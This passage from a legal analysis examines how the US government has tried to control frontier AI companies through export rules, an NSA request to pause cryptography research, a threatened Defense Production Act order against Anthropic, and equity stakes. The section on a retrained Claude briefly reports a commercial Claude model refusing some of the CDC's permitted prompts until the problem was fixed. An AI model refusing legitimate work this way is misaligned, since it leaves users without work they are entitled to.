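Whether the order was lawful depends largely on whether using a model counts as receiving its technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that handing over a model's weights probably counts as releasing technology, but that answering a prompt probably does not. The user never sees the weights, and BIS had earlier said that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The regulation also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even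 though a determined engineer can reverse-engineer it. Commerce's best reply is distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. The essay finds that reply weak because a program can also be copied from its object code. It adds that the regulation Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in a few named countries, while the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

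A court has another reason to doubt that BIS has power over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export. Before BIS issued the November rule, which restricts some Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad, it had urged Congress to pass a bill giving it power over remote access. That request makes it harder for BIS to claim that it already had the power. The November rule is still easier to defend than the June letter, because it applies to exported chips, whereas a prompt sent to a server in Virginia involves no exported hardware.

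Published weights are generally exempt. The main constitutional objection to restricting unpublished weights is free speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program, and federal judges sided with him before the government relaxed the rule. The Institute for Law & AI thinks weights have a weaker claim to free speech protection than source code, because people cannot read weights.

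### The cryptography request of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to newer encryption immediately, after AI companies had privately told the government of previously unknown weaknesses in current systems, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The next day *The New York Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that some weeks earlier the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, noted on 4 December that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report.

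In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the two companies said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, and pose no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had reported the flaws promptly, consulted the government on what to disclose, and restricted access to the findings, and that they would not publish their methods. The statement does not mention a request to pause, but it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

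AFP, in *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took this as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing. That reading is fair because the companies describe their testing in the present tense, but they could have cut back without saying so. VandeHei, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), reports that the administration did ask for a pause and that it is unclear whether every company agreed. He adds that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

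If both companies had refused and the NSA had asked government lawyers for an order instead, the Atomic Energy Act would not have helped, because a method of breaking codes is not nuclear data. The Invention Secrecy Act would have helped only if one of the companies had applied for a patent, and even then an order would have stopped that company from disclosing the method but not from continuing the research.

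Export controls would have given the government some control over the work. The Commerce Department's list already includes software and technology for defeating encryption, so the findings are easier to control than model weights. Exceptions let companies share much of this material with their own foreign staff, but Commerce could try to close those exceptions by letter, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. Basic research is normally exempt if the researchers intend to publish it and have not agreed to keep it secret for commercial or security reasons. Two companies that say they are withholding their methods would struggle to claim that exemption. The government could therefore have forced foreign researchers off the work, which would have shrunk the teams, but it could not have used the same law to make American researchers stop or report to the NSA.

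No other statute clearly fills that gap. Classification, under the executive order President Obama signed in 2009, covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. The president could have claimed an inherent power, but the steel ruling makes that risky domestically. The companies could add that the Computer Security Act of 1987 made a civilian agency, not the NSA, responsible for the security of most federal computers. That law does not cover private research, so it is only modest evidence of what Congress wanted.

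So the NSA needed the companies' consent. If the companies had agreed and the small team had worked under a government contract, officials could have classified its results, and staff who disclosed them could have faced prosecution.

It is unclear how free the companies were to refuse. The review of new models under the June 2026 executive order is voluntary on paper, but HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions how voluntary it can be when Commerce put export controls on Anthropic's newest model soon afterwards. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 Sol model that month at the administration's request, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".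 He approves of the NSA's approach, and there is a case for it because officials can act within days and a public order would have told attackers where to look. But it leaves courts very little to review, since a request is not normally a final decision that a company can challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act. A company could sue over a threat, because the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech, but it would have to prove the threat and be willing to oppose the government in public.

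### How far the atomic comparison goes

The 1946 Act was unusually easy to pass because there was little private property to take. The government had spent about $2 billion on the wartime bomb project and already owned the main plants and nearly all the fissile material, so the Act mostly moved public property from the Army to a civilian commission. Private investors paid for today's leading AI models, so a similar law for AI would be a taking that the government had to pay for. It would also disrupt a large civilian market, which atomic power did not have in 1946.

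Fissile material also made the monopoly enforceable. Enriching uranium for the first bombs took enormous factories, one of them half a mile long, and inspectors could weigh what came out. A model's weights are files, and anyone with access can copy them and leave the original intact. A government that owned every lawful copy of a model could not be sure there were no others. The closest equivalent to fissile material is advanced chips. Few companies can make them, and a large data centre cannot hide them. But chips have many other uses, and private companies around the world already own large numbers of them. A chip monopoly like the one created for fissile material in 1946 would mean taking over much of the cloud computing industry.

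The cryptographic findings resemble atomic secrets more closely than AI models do, because few people hold them and the knowledge is dangerous by itself. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work, and a pause would limit what there is to steal. Goldwasser's argument only partly addresses this fear, because it concerns rivals who make the discovery independently. But secrecy creates a problem here that it did not in 1946. Ordinary people did not need to know how a bomb worked to be safe from it, but banks, hospitals and software companies have to know that their encryption is failing before they will pay to replace it. The NSA evidently accepted this, since it issued a public warning while keeping the details secret.

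Secrecy gained the United States little time even with atomic weapons. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, three years after the 1946 Act, with help from spies who had worked inside the wartime project. Britain, which the Act cut off from American research, built its own. If Congress wanted a model for AI, the 1954 Act would fit better than the 1946 one, because it allows private ownership but requires a federal licence to operate. If Congress declares war or a national emergency, the 1954 Act also lets the regulator recapture nuclear material or operate a licensed plant itself. The regulator must then pay the owner just compensation.

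## The threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without Anthropic's limits on military use. It never issued an order, so no court has decided whether the Act would have allowed one. That would depend on what the order demanded, because the Act gives the government much more power over when a company delivers than over what it sells.

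### How the talks broke down

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's later lawsuit. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports the company's statement that it was the first to put frontier models on classified government networks. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies. That July, Anthropic and three other American AI companies signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's contract was to run for two years.

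Users had to accept a usage policy. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce those limits only through the contract, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The Pentagon did not treat this as a danger at the time and, while the limits were in force, gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

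In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by telling officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

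Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave results. He objected to surveillance because lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible, so the military could collect far more about Americans than they intended. A promise to stay within the law would not address either concern. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

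The Pentagon's objection was mainly about who decides. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had raised the idea of exceptions at a 4 December meeting, but that the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time to get one. A commander cannot reasonably wait for a supplier's approval in the middle of an operation. Anthropic could answer that it was offering to loosen limits that had until then been absolute, and the court found no evidence that it had sought any other role in operations.

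Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said that the department's many other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the DPA to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

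Hegseth was right that he had other suppliers. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, other leading developers had by then reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems.

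Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. A federal judge later found the designation hard to reconcile with Hegseth's threat to treat the company as essential. The Pentagon did not invoke the DPA, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026).

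### What the Act lets the president do

The DPA originally had seven titles. In 1953 Congress let four lapse, including the requisition power, and kept Titles I, III and VII, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Title III funds production through loans, purchases and subsidies, which cannot force an unwilling company to sell. The Trump administration said in October 2026 that it would use the Act to spend $150 million on boosting petrol and diesel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

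Title I lets the president put defence contracts first and require any capable company to accept them "for the purpose of assuring such priority". The wider allocation power lets him direct goods and services around the economy "upon such conditions" as he thinks the national defence needs. An ordinary priority order for Claude would put the Pentagon ahead of other customers for the same product, but the Pentagon's complaint was not about delay. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, regards the power to issue such orders as well established, and the government regularly uses it to buy software.

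Under Title I, the president may control the general distribution of a material in the marketplace only if he finds that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting civilian supply enough to cause real hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) summarises these findings as a requirement for any use of Title I, but the text of the Defense Production Act requires them only for market-wide control. An order for one company to serve the military would therefore probably not need them, whereas an order rationing Claude among all of Anthropic's customers probably would. The president would struggle to argue that Claude is scarce, because Anthropic can run as many copies as its computers allow.

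Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order risks a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison, and the government can ask a court for an injunction. The fine is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size, but the prison term would matter to its executives. Rozenshtein expects that a developer would comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days.

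A company that complies with a DPA order is not liable for damages that result, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If Anthropic had delayed a bank's work to serve the Pentagon, the bank could not have successfully sued it for the delay. The protection does not include reimbursement for claims a company settles. Some makers of the herbicide Agent Orange, which they had produced under DPA orders during the Vietnam War, settled veterans' claims and then asked the government to repay them. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to.

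Title VII holds the definitions and several smaller powers. One lets competitors cooperate on defence needs with some protection from antitrust law, and Trump has used it for munitions and nuclear energy, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*. Another lets the president demand information from companies, which is how the Act was first applied to AI. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report on their training, safety tests and handling of model weights. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, covered the first safety-test reports in January 2024. Trump later rescinded the order.

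In Rozenshtein's view, the 2023 reporting rules both hurt and help Anthropic. They make it harder for the company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But having to answer questions is a far milder duty than having to supply a product, and Republicans had called even the reporting rules overreach.

### When a supplier may refuse

Under the Commerce Department's rules (15 C.F.R. § 700.13), a company must normally accept every priority order, and it may not charge more or set different terms than it would for a comparable ordinary order. But unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, it may refuse if the buyer is "unwilling or unable to meet regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". It must apply these exceptions to all its customers alike.

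Anthropic's two limits look like regularly established terms, because they were in every version of the policy that the Pentagon's partners had accepted. Government lawyers could argue that the company's terms were not regular, since it had loosened them for the military and then offered to drop most of what remained. Anthropic has the better argument, because a seller who bargains over some of its terms does not give up the others.

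The right to refuse is still weak protection, because the Commerce Department can override it. Hegseth could not have done that alone, because presidents have delegated most of this authority to Commerce, and the Pentagon places its priority orders with Commerce's permission. If the Commerce Secretary had agreed to help him, Anthropic would have had to rely on the Act itself for protection.

### Claude without the usage terms

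The Pentagon most likely wanted the existing model with the two limits removed from the contract. According to Rozenshtein, the government would argue that Claude is the same model with the same weights and only the contract changes, while Anthropic would argue that the conditions of use are part of its product and that it offers Claude without them to nobody. He cites Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, for the view that neither argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power, which includes the phrase "upon such conditions", arguably favours the government.

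Evidence from the lawsuit supports the government's description of the product. Because Anthropic could not enforce its limits technically, the software on the Pentagon's machines would have been the same with or without them. A Defense Production Act order would have protected the Pentagon from a breach-of-contract claim but given it little else that it did not already have.

The allocation power is a weaker basis for the threat than its wording suggests. The government last used it widely during the Korean War, to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian production. James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, says its broad wording is the kind that government lawyers slip into bills "when no one is watching". The Commerce Department's rules reserve allocation for cases where priority orders cannot meet defence needs or would badly disrupt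 the economy, and the Pentagon had no shortage of Claude. The power to compel acceptance of orders has a similar weakness, because Congress granted it to assure priority, which makes most sense when a supplier has other customers waiting.

The California energy crisis gives the government a stronger precedent. In January 2001 natural gas suppliers were refusing to sell to Pacific Gas and Electric, a utility close to bankruptcy, because they doubted that it would pay. The Clinton administration used the DPA to make them keep selling, and the Bush administration continued the order into February. The government overrode the sellers' normal terms for an existing product, but those terms concerned credit, and millions of people risked losing gas or power. Overriding a term about what the buyer may do with the product would go further.

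A court would be more likely to uphold this demand than any other the Pentagon could have made, especially if the Commerce Department had formally withdrawn the right to refuse and officials had shown that no other model could do the same work on classified networks. Hegseth's remark about having many other vendors would have made the lack of an alternative harder to show.

### A retrained Claude

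Changing the contract would not have changed how Claude behaves. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. If Claude Gov had refused to help with a surveillance task, the Pentagon would have needed a different model.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and must train a new model to replace it. An order for a retrained Claude therefore looks like an order for something Anthropic does not supply. Baker reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security believe they can make companies accept contracts for products those companies do not ordinarily make. He thinks Congress would have had to grant that power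 clearly, and that it did not.

The ventilator orders of 2020 are the best-known example of the agencies' broad view. On 27 March, Trump told his health secretary to use the DPA to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators, which it had never produced. Within two weeks GM had a $489 million contract for 30,000 of them. GM had already been working with Ventec, a small ventilator maker, on a plan to build them, and it never challenged the order. The case shows how officials read the Act when a company was willing to do the work, but it is little help in predicting how a judge would rule if a company refused.

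The government could also argue that retraining is a "service" under the Act because, as Rozenshtein points out, the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item. Officials could add that Anthropic had already made a special version of Claude for national security customers, so adapting models for the government was a service it performed.

He doubts that this would persuade a court, partly because of the clear-authorisation rule in *West Virginia v. EPA*. He compares the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders in support of their own proceedings. The Pentagon would have started from a stronger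 position because the DPA expressly allows compulsion.

Free speech would be a further obstacle. If choices about training are editorial choices, an order to train Claude to drop its objections would compel Anthropic to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that principle extends, and it is unsettled whether it covers training a model.

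The work would also be hard to compel. Title I excludes contracts of employment, so the president could order the company to retrain Claude but could not order any particular researcher to take part. Anthropic says that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose. Some of its staff would probably have resigned.

### The weights

An order for Claude's weights would have been useful to the Pentagon because, with its own copy, it could have hired another contractor to retrain the model without the help or consent of Anthropic's staff.

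The DPA's wording supports such an order better than the "articles or materials" of section 18, because the Act defines materials to include products and the technical information needed to use them. The Pentagon could also point out that Anthropic already provides its models to the department or to a main contractor for installation on military systems, and cannot access them afterwards. An order for the weights could therefore look like an order for something the Pentagon already receives.

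Anthropic would say that it lets customers run those models but does not sell anyone a copy to keep, open up and alter. That is the better description of its business. It also means that an order for the weights would be hard to price. A company that fills a priority order for steel charges its usual price, but the weights of a leading closed model have no market price, so officials would in effect be setting the price of the company's most valuable asset without its consent.

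That is close to what the lapsed requisition title allowed, and Anthropic could claim that the government had taken its property. A judge would have good reason to doubt that Congress let the power to take property lapse but kept the same power in a title about the order of deliveries. The Pentagon would have a better case if it asked for a licence to run the current model on its own machines for a fixed period. But it would then be back to arguing over usage terms, and it would have no right to retrain the model.

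### Why the threat could work without an order

Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth only had to make the threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour, whether or not he could win in court. He quotes Baker's remark that the mere availability of a power can be "sufficient leverage" to get a result without using it. The uncertainty that weakened the government's position in court also made litigation risky for Anthropic.

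3M faced similar pressure in April 2020. Trump invoked the DPA to obtain 3M's respirator masks, and his administration asked the company to stop exporting American-made masks to Canada and Latin America. 3M objected publicly that this would have serious humanitarian consequences. Within days they agreed that 3M would import 166.5 million masks from China and keep exporting. 3M could settle because the government wanted more masks and the company could get them elsewhere. Anthropic had no equivalent to offer, since the Pentagon was asking it to give up a principle that its rivals had not insisted on.

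Informal government pressure can have legal effect. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an aircraft maker had delivered airliners late because officials had asked it to put Vietnam War work first, often without a formal order. A federal appeals court held that the DPA's protection from liability could extend to delays caused by informal requests. A company that complies with such a request therefore has some protection against claims from its other customers.

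A formal order would have given Anthropic something definite to challenge, and a judge could have blocked it within days. This may be one reason the Pentagon never issued one, although no official has said so.

### Renewal and proposed amendments

Title I is temporary. Congress has renewed the DPA's provisions at least 53 times since 1950 and has occasionally let them lapse. The most recent lapse began on 1 October 2025. The talks with Anthropic started that autumn, so for part of the autumn the Pentagon had no Title I power it could threaten to use. The previous lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, spanned the Gulf War, when President Bush used the older laws on compulsory orders.

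| Law | New expiry date of the DPA |
|---|---|
| Stopgap funding law, November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| Annual defence act, December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Stopgap funding law, September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

The 2025 dates come from the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) and an earlier version of the same paper. The text of the latest extension is in the Congressional Record (2026). Negotiators will probably extend government funding again until March, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY '26*, but that would renew Title I only if Congress again added a clause about the DPA. Without a renewal, the president could not issue new compulsory orders under the Act, but a few sections never expire, including the protection from liability and the power to approve cooperation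 between competitors.

Democrats responded to the ultimatum by criticising it and trying to amend the law. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, in a statement on the Senate Banking Committee's website, accused Hegseth of using the Act to "extort American companies". On 4 March Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district is in Silicon Valley, proposed an amendment to stop agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to let the government use high-risk technology in ways that could harm Americans. The House Financial Services Committee rejected it by 25 votes to 16, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). As Nextgov describes it, the amendment would not have stopped a president from ordering Anthropic to supply Claude.

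The committee's main bill would do more to limit compulsion, though its sponsors did not write it for this dispute. Representative Warren Davidson and four colleagues from both parties introduced the DPA Modernization Act on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, and the committee approved it 41–0 in April. The bill would renew the DPA until 2031 and allow Title I orders only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. It would also raise the maximum fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000 and create a subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate by mid-August. Davidson also offered the text as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

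The new limit would be fairly easy to meet, because dozens of national emergencies are already in force, one of them dating from 1979, and a president can declare another by signing a proclamation. But the president would have to tie the order to a particular emergency, and Hegseth's public case in February 2026 rested on a principle about who controls military technology rather than on an emergency. The bill would not settle whether a usage limit is part of the product or a term of sale, so a company in Anthropic's position would still have to argue that point in court.

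## Government shareholdings, from AIG and Intel to the proposals for OpenAI

The legal limits on compulsion matter much less when a company agrees to give the government a stake. Usually the company issues new shares to the government in return for a loan, a grant or an official approval. The board approves the deal, and the new shares reduce every existing shareholder's fraction of the company. The government's influence depends on the rights attached to its shares. In 2008 the US government took most of the votes in the insurer AIG. Its 2025 stake in Intel gives it almost no influence, while a single share in US Steel, issued the same year, lets it veto a list of company decisions.

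### AIG: a rescue loan in return for 79.9 per cent

American International Group (AIG) was one of the world's largest insurers when it ran out of cash in September 2008. It had guaranteed mortgage-linked securities, and as their value fell, its trading partners demanded collateral that it did not have. On 16 September, the day after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, AIG's board accepted a loan of up to $85 billion from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In return, the government received a 79.9 per cent stake with equivalent voting rights. It also replaced the chief executive.

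The legal basis was section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which let the central bank lend in "unusual and exigent circumstances" to a company that could not borrow elsewhere. The section covered interest and collateral but did not mention shares. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by the insurer's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued for about $40 billion. It argued that the stake was either a taking or an illegal exaction, meaning property the government obtains without legal authority.

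In 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that section 13(3) did not authorise the Federal Reserve to demand equity. The government had argued that AIG's board voted for the deal, but he gave the vote little weight because the company had no bargaining power. He still awarded Starr nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would probably have been worthless.

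A federal appeals court threw out the finding of illegality in 2017. It held that only AIG could bring the claim, because any harm from issuing shares too cheaply fell on the company as a whole. AIG's board had already decided not to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so no appeals court has decided whether an agency with a power to lend may ask for shares. The rule about who can sue would be a serious obstacle for an investor who objected to a similar deal with an AI developer.

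The Treasury sold its last AIG shares in December 2012, and the government reported a profit of $22.7 billion on the whole rescue. It could not use the same law to rescue a single AI developer today, because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the Federal Reserve to make emergency loans through programmes open to many borrowers.

### Intel: unpaid grants become shares

By the summer of 2025, Intel had delayed a factory in Ohio and planned to lay off workers in Oregon and Arizona. Trump had also called for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Within days, Trump and Tan had a deal. In a CNBC interview of 2 July 2026, reproduced in Senate Democrats' *Transcript* (2026), Trump recalled his opening offer: "I can solve your problem, but I want 10% of the company."

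The US government agreed to invest $8.9 billion in Intel for a 9.9 per cent stake, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. All of the money had already been awarded to Intel but not yet paid, including grants under the CHIPS Act, which Congress funded in 2022 to increase chip production in the United States. Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US stake in Nvidia, report says* puts the stake at 433.3 million shares, which works out at about $20.50 each, below the market price of nearly $25.

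The government has no board seat and no special rights to information or to a say in how Intel is run. By Intel's account, the government also agreed to vote with the board on most questions. It received a warrant, a right to buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share, but can use it only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business. Nearly all the control the government got comes from this warrant, which discourages Intel from selling its factories.

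Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* concludes that the Intel deal probably complies with the letter of the CHIPS Act but not its spirit. The Act allows the Commerce Department to give "financial assistance" and to make contracts on whatever terms it considers appropriate, and it neither permits nor forbids taking equity. In 2022, Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed an amendment requiring recipients to give the government equity or warrants, but the Senate never adopted it. That is weak evidence against the deal, because declining to require equity is different from banning it. The stronger objection is that the department released Intel from most of its obligations under the grant and used money Congress had voted for building factories to buy shares.

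The rise in Intel's shares had made the stake worth $36 billion by April 2026, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*.

### US Steel: vetoes from a single share

Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, agreed in 2023 to buy US Steel. President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025 on national security grounds. Trump reopened the question and approved the deal that June, on condition that US Steel issue the government a "golden share", a share with special rights that carries no claim on profits. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that without the president's consent the company may not:

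- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or its legal home out of the United States,
- change its name,
- cut or delay $14 billion of promised investment,
- move production or jobs abroad,
- close or idle plants before agreed dates, except for normal temporary stoppages.

The government also chooses one independent director. While Trump is in office, US Steel's charter gives the vetoes to him by name or to someone he picks, and afterwards to the Treasury and Commerce departments. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but dropped the plan after Lutnick warned that Trump would use the golden share, according to *The Wall Street Journal*.

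The legal basis was the one part of the DPA that deals with foreign buyers. It allows the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, to review foreign purchases of American businesses and to "negotiate, enter into or impose" conditions that reduce a security risk. The government had always used contracts for this, but as Lawfare observes, the text does not rule out a share. Nippon Steel could also have refused and abandoned the purchase.

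CFIUS could use the same method on an AI developer only if a foreign investor were buying control of the company, or a smaller stake that came with a board seat or access to sensitive technology. It has no power over a share sale to American investors.

### What the statutes allow

Almost no federal law expressly allows an agency to take shares in an American company. The clearest exception is the law that created the US International Development Finance Corporation, which may buy minority stakes, but the corporation's purpose is development abroad. For other deals, officials have to rely on general wording about grants, purchases or contracts.

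The Pentagon has a weaker legal basis for buying shares than the Commerce Department. In 2025 it bought $400 million of stock in MP Materials, which mines and processes rare earths, and in January 2026 it announced a $1 billion investment in the missile business of L3Harris, one of its own suppliers. Press (2026) argues in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s Equity Stakes* that these purchases are probably unlawful. The White House had asked Congress to include a power to buy equity in the annual defence act for 2026, but Congress left it out.

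Officials have pointed to two existing laws. One is Title III of the DPA, which lets the president "make provision" for purchases of industrial resources and for the development of production capabilities. Buying shares could count as developing production, or the Pentagon could treat raising capital as a "service" that it buys. Press doubts both readings. Congress first used "make provision" in 1951, under the heading "Purchases of raw materials". Title II then gave the government power to acquire property, and would have been largely unnecessary if Title III had already done so. The president must also certify a shortfall, notify Congress and, for spending above $50 million, get prior authorisation, although he can waive some of these requirements. The Pentagon has disclosed neither a certification nor a waiver.

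The other law is the statute behind the Industrial Base Fund, which supports defence suppliers. In 2025 Congress gave the fund billions of dollars for "investments", which could naturally include shares, in critical minerals and rocket motors. But in December 2025 Congress listed the permitted uses of the fund's money and did not include buying equity. That list is the strongest evidence against the Pentagon's authority to buy shares through the fund, since it is recent and deals with the fund directly.

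The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 also bars any agency from acquiring a corporation "to act as an agency" unless a law specifically authorises it. A passive 10 per cent stake probably avoids the ban because the government does not control the company or use it to do public work. A controlling stake in an AI developer that then built models for the state would be much harder to defend without a new statute.

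### Who could sue, and when consent is not free

The weak legal basis may matter little in practice, because a company that has agreed to a deal seldom challenges it. Lawfare suggests three other possible plaintiffs: a company that lost a grant because it refused to give up shares, a competitor, and a shareholder whose stake has shrunk. After the AIG case, the shareholder's chances look poor, at least against the government.

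A competitor has a better legal route if the government owns shares in a company it buys from. Federal law lets a losing bidder challenge the award of a contract, and Press argues that the bidder could claim the Pentagon was not impartial because it stood to profit from the winner. No court has ruled on this argument. If the Pentagon owned part of OpenAI and chose it over Google or Anthropic for a large contract, the losing bidder could make this claim. Officials could weaken it by having another department hold the shares.

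Sometimes the government gets consent by withholding something the company needs. AIG needed a loan to survive the week, Nippon Steel needed approval to buy U.S. Steel, and Intel risked losing grant money if it missed its building commitments. Congress can attach conditions to a grant fairly freely, since nobody has a right to one, but it has less freedom to attach them to permission to do business. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, and argued that they could grow something else instead. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, because selling produce is not a special benefit that officials can offer in exchange for property.

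An AI developer could rely on *Horne* if officials demanded shares before letting it release or export a model. For exports, it could also argue that the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application. The government has already come close to charging such a fee. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* explains that, under a January 2026 rule, part of the proceeds from certain AI chip sales to China must go to the government. The companies would have to sue to challenge the rule, and Nvidia has an obvious reason not to, because the rule lets it sell.

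Officials have put pressure on AI developers, though no evidence has emerged that they have used it to obtain shares. Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, vowed in an interview to use export controls and other executive powers on AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

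### The 2026 proposals

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first suggested to Trump in early 2025 that the government should hold shares in AI companies. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth of AI. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reported in early June that officials had held preliminary talks with major AI companies about voluntarily giving the government shares, possibly to pay for a dividend to every household.

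On 5 June Trump confirmed the talks, telling reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public" (NOTUS, *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives About Acquiring ‘Pieces’*). He said he had spoken to "all of them", according to Fortune (2026), although a person familiar with the matter had told NOTUS that Anthropic was not discussing equity with the administration. The announcement surprised some of the companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*.

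Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that people in the industry were thinking of stakes of 1 to 5 per cent. In early July several outlets reported that OpenAI might give the US government 5 per cent (e.g. Deutscher, 2026). Mint reported that Altman also suggested other leading AI companies put similar stakes into a government-run fund. When CNBC asked Trump about the offer, he talked about Intel instead.

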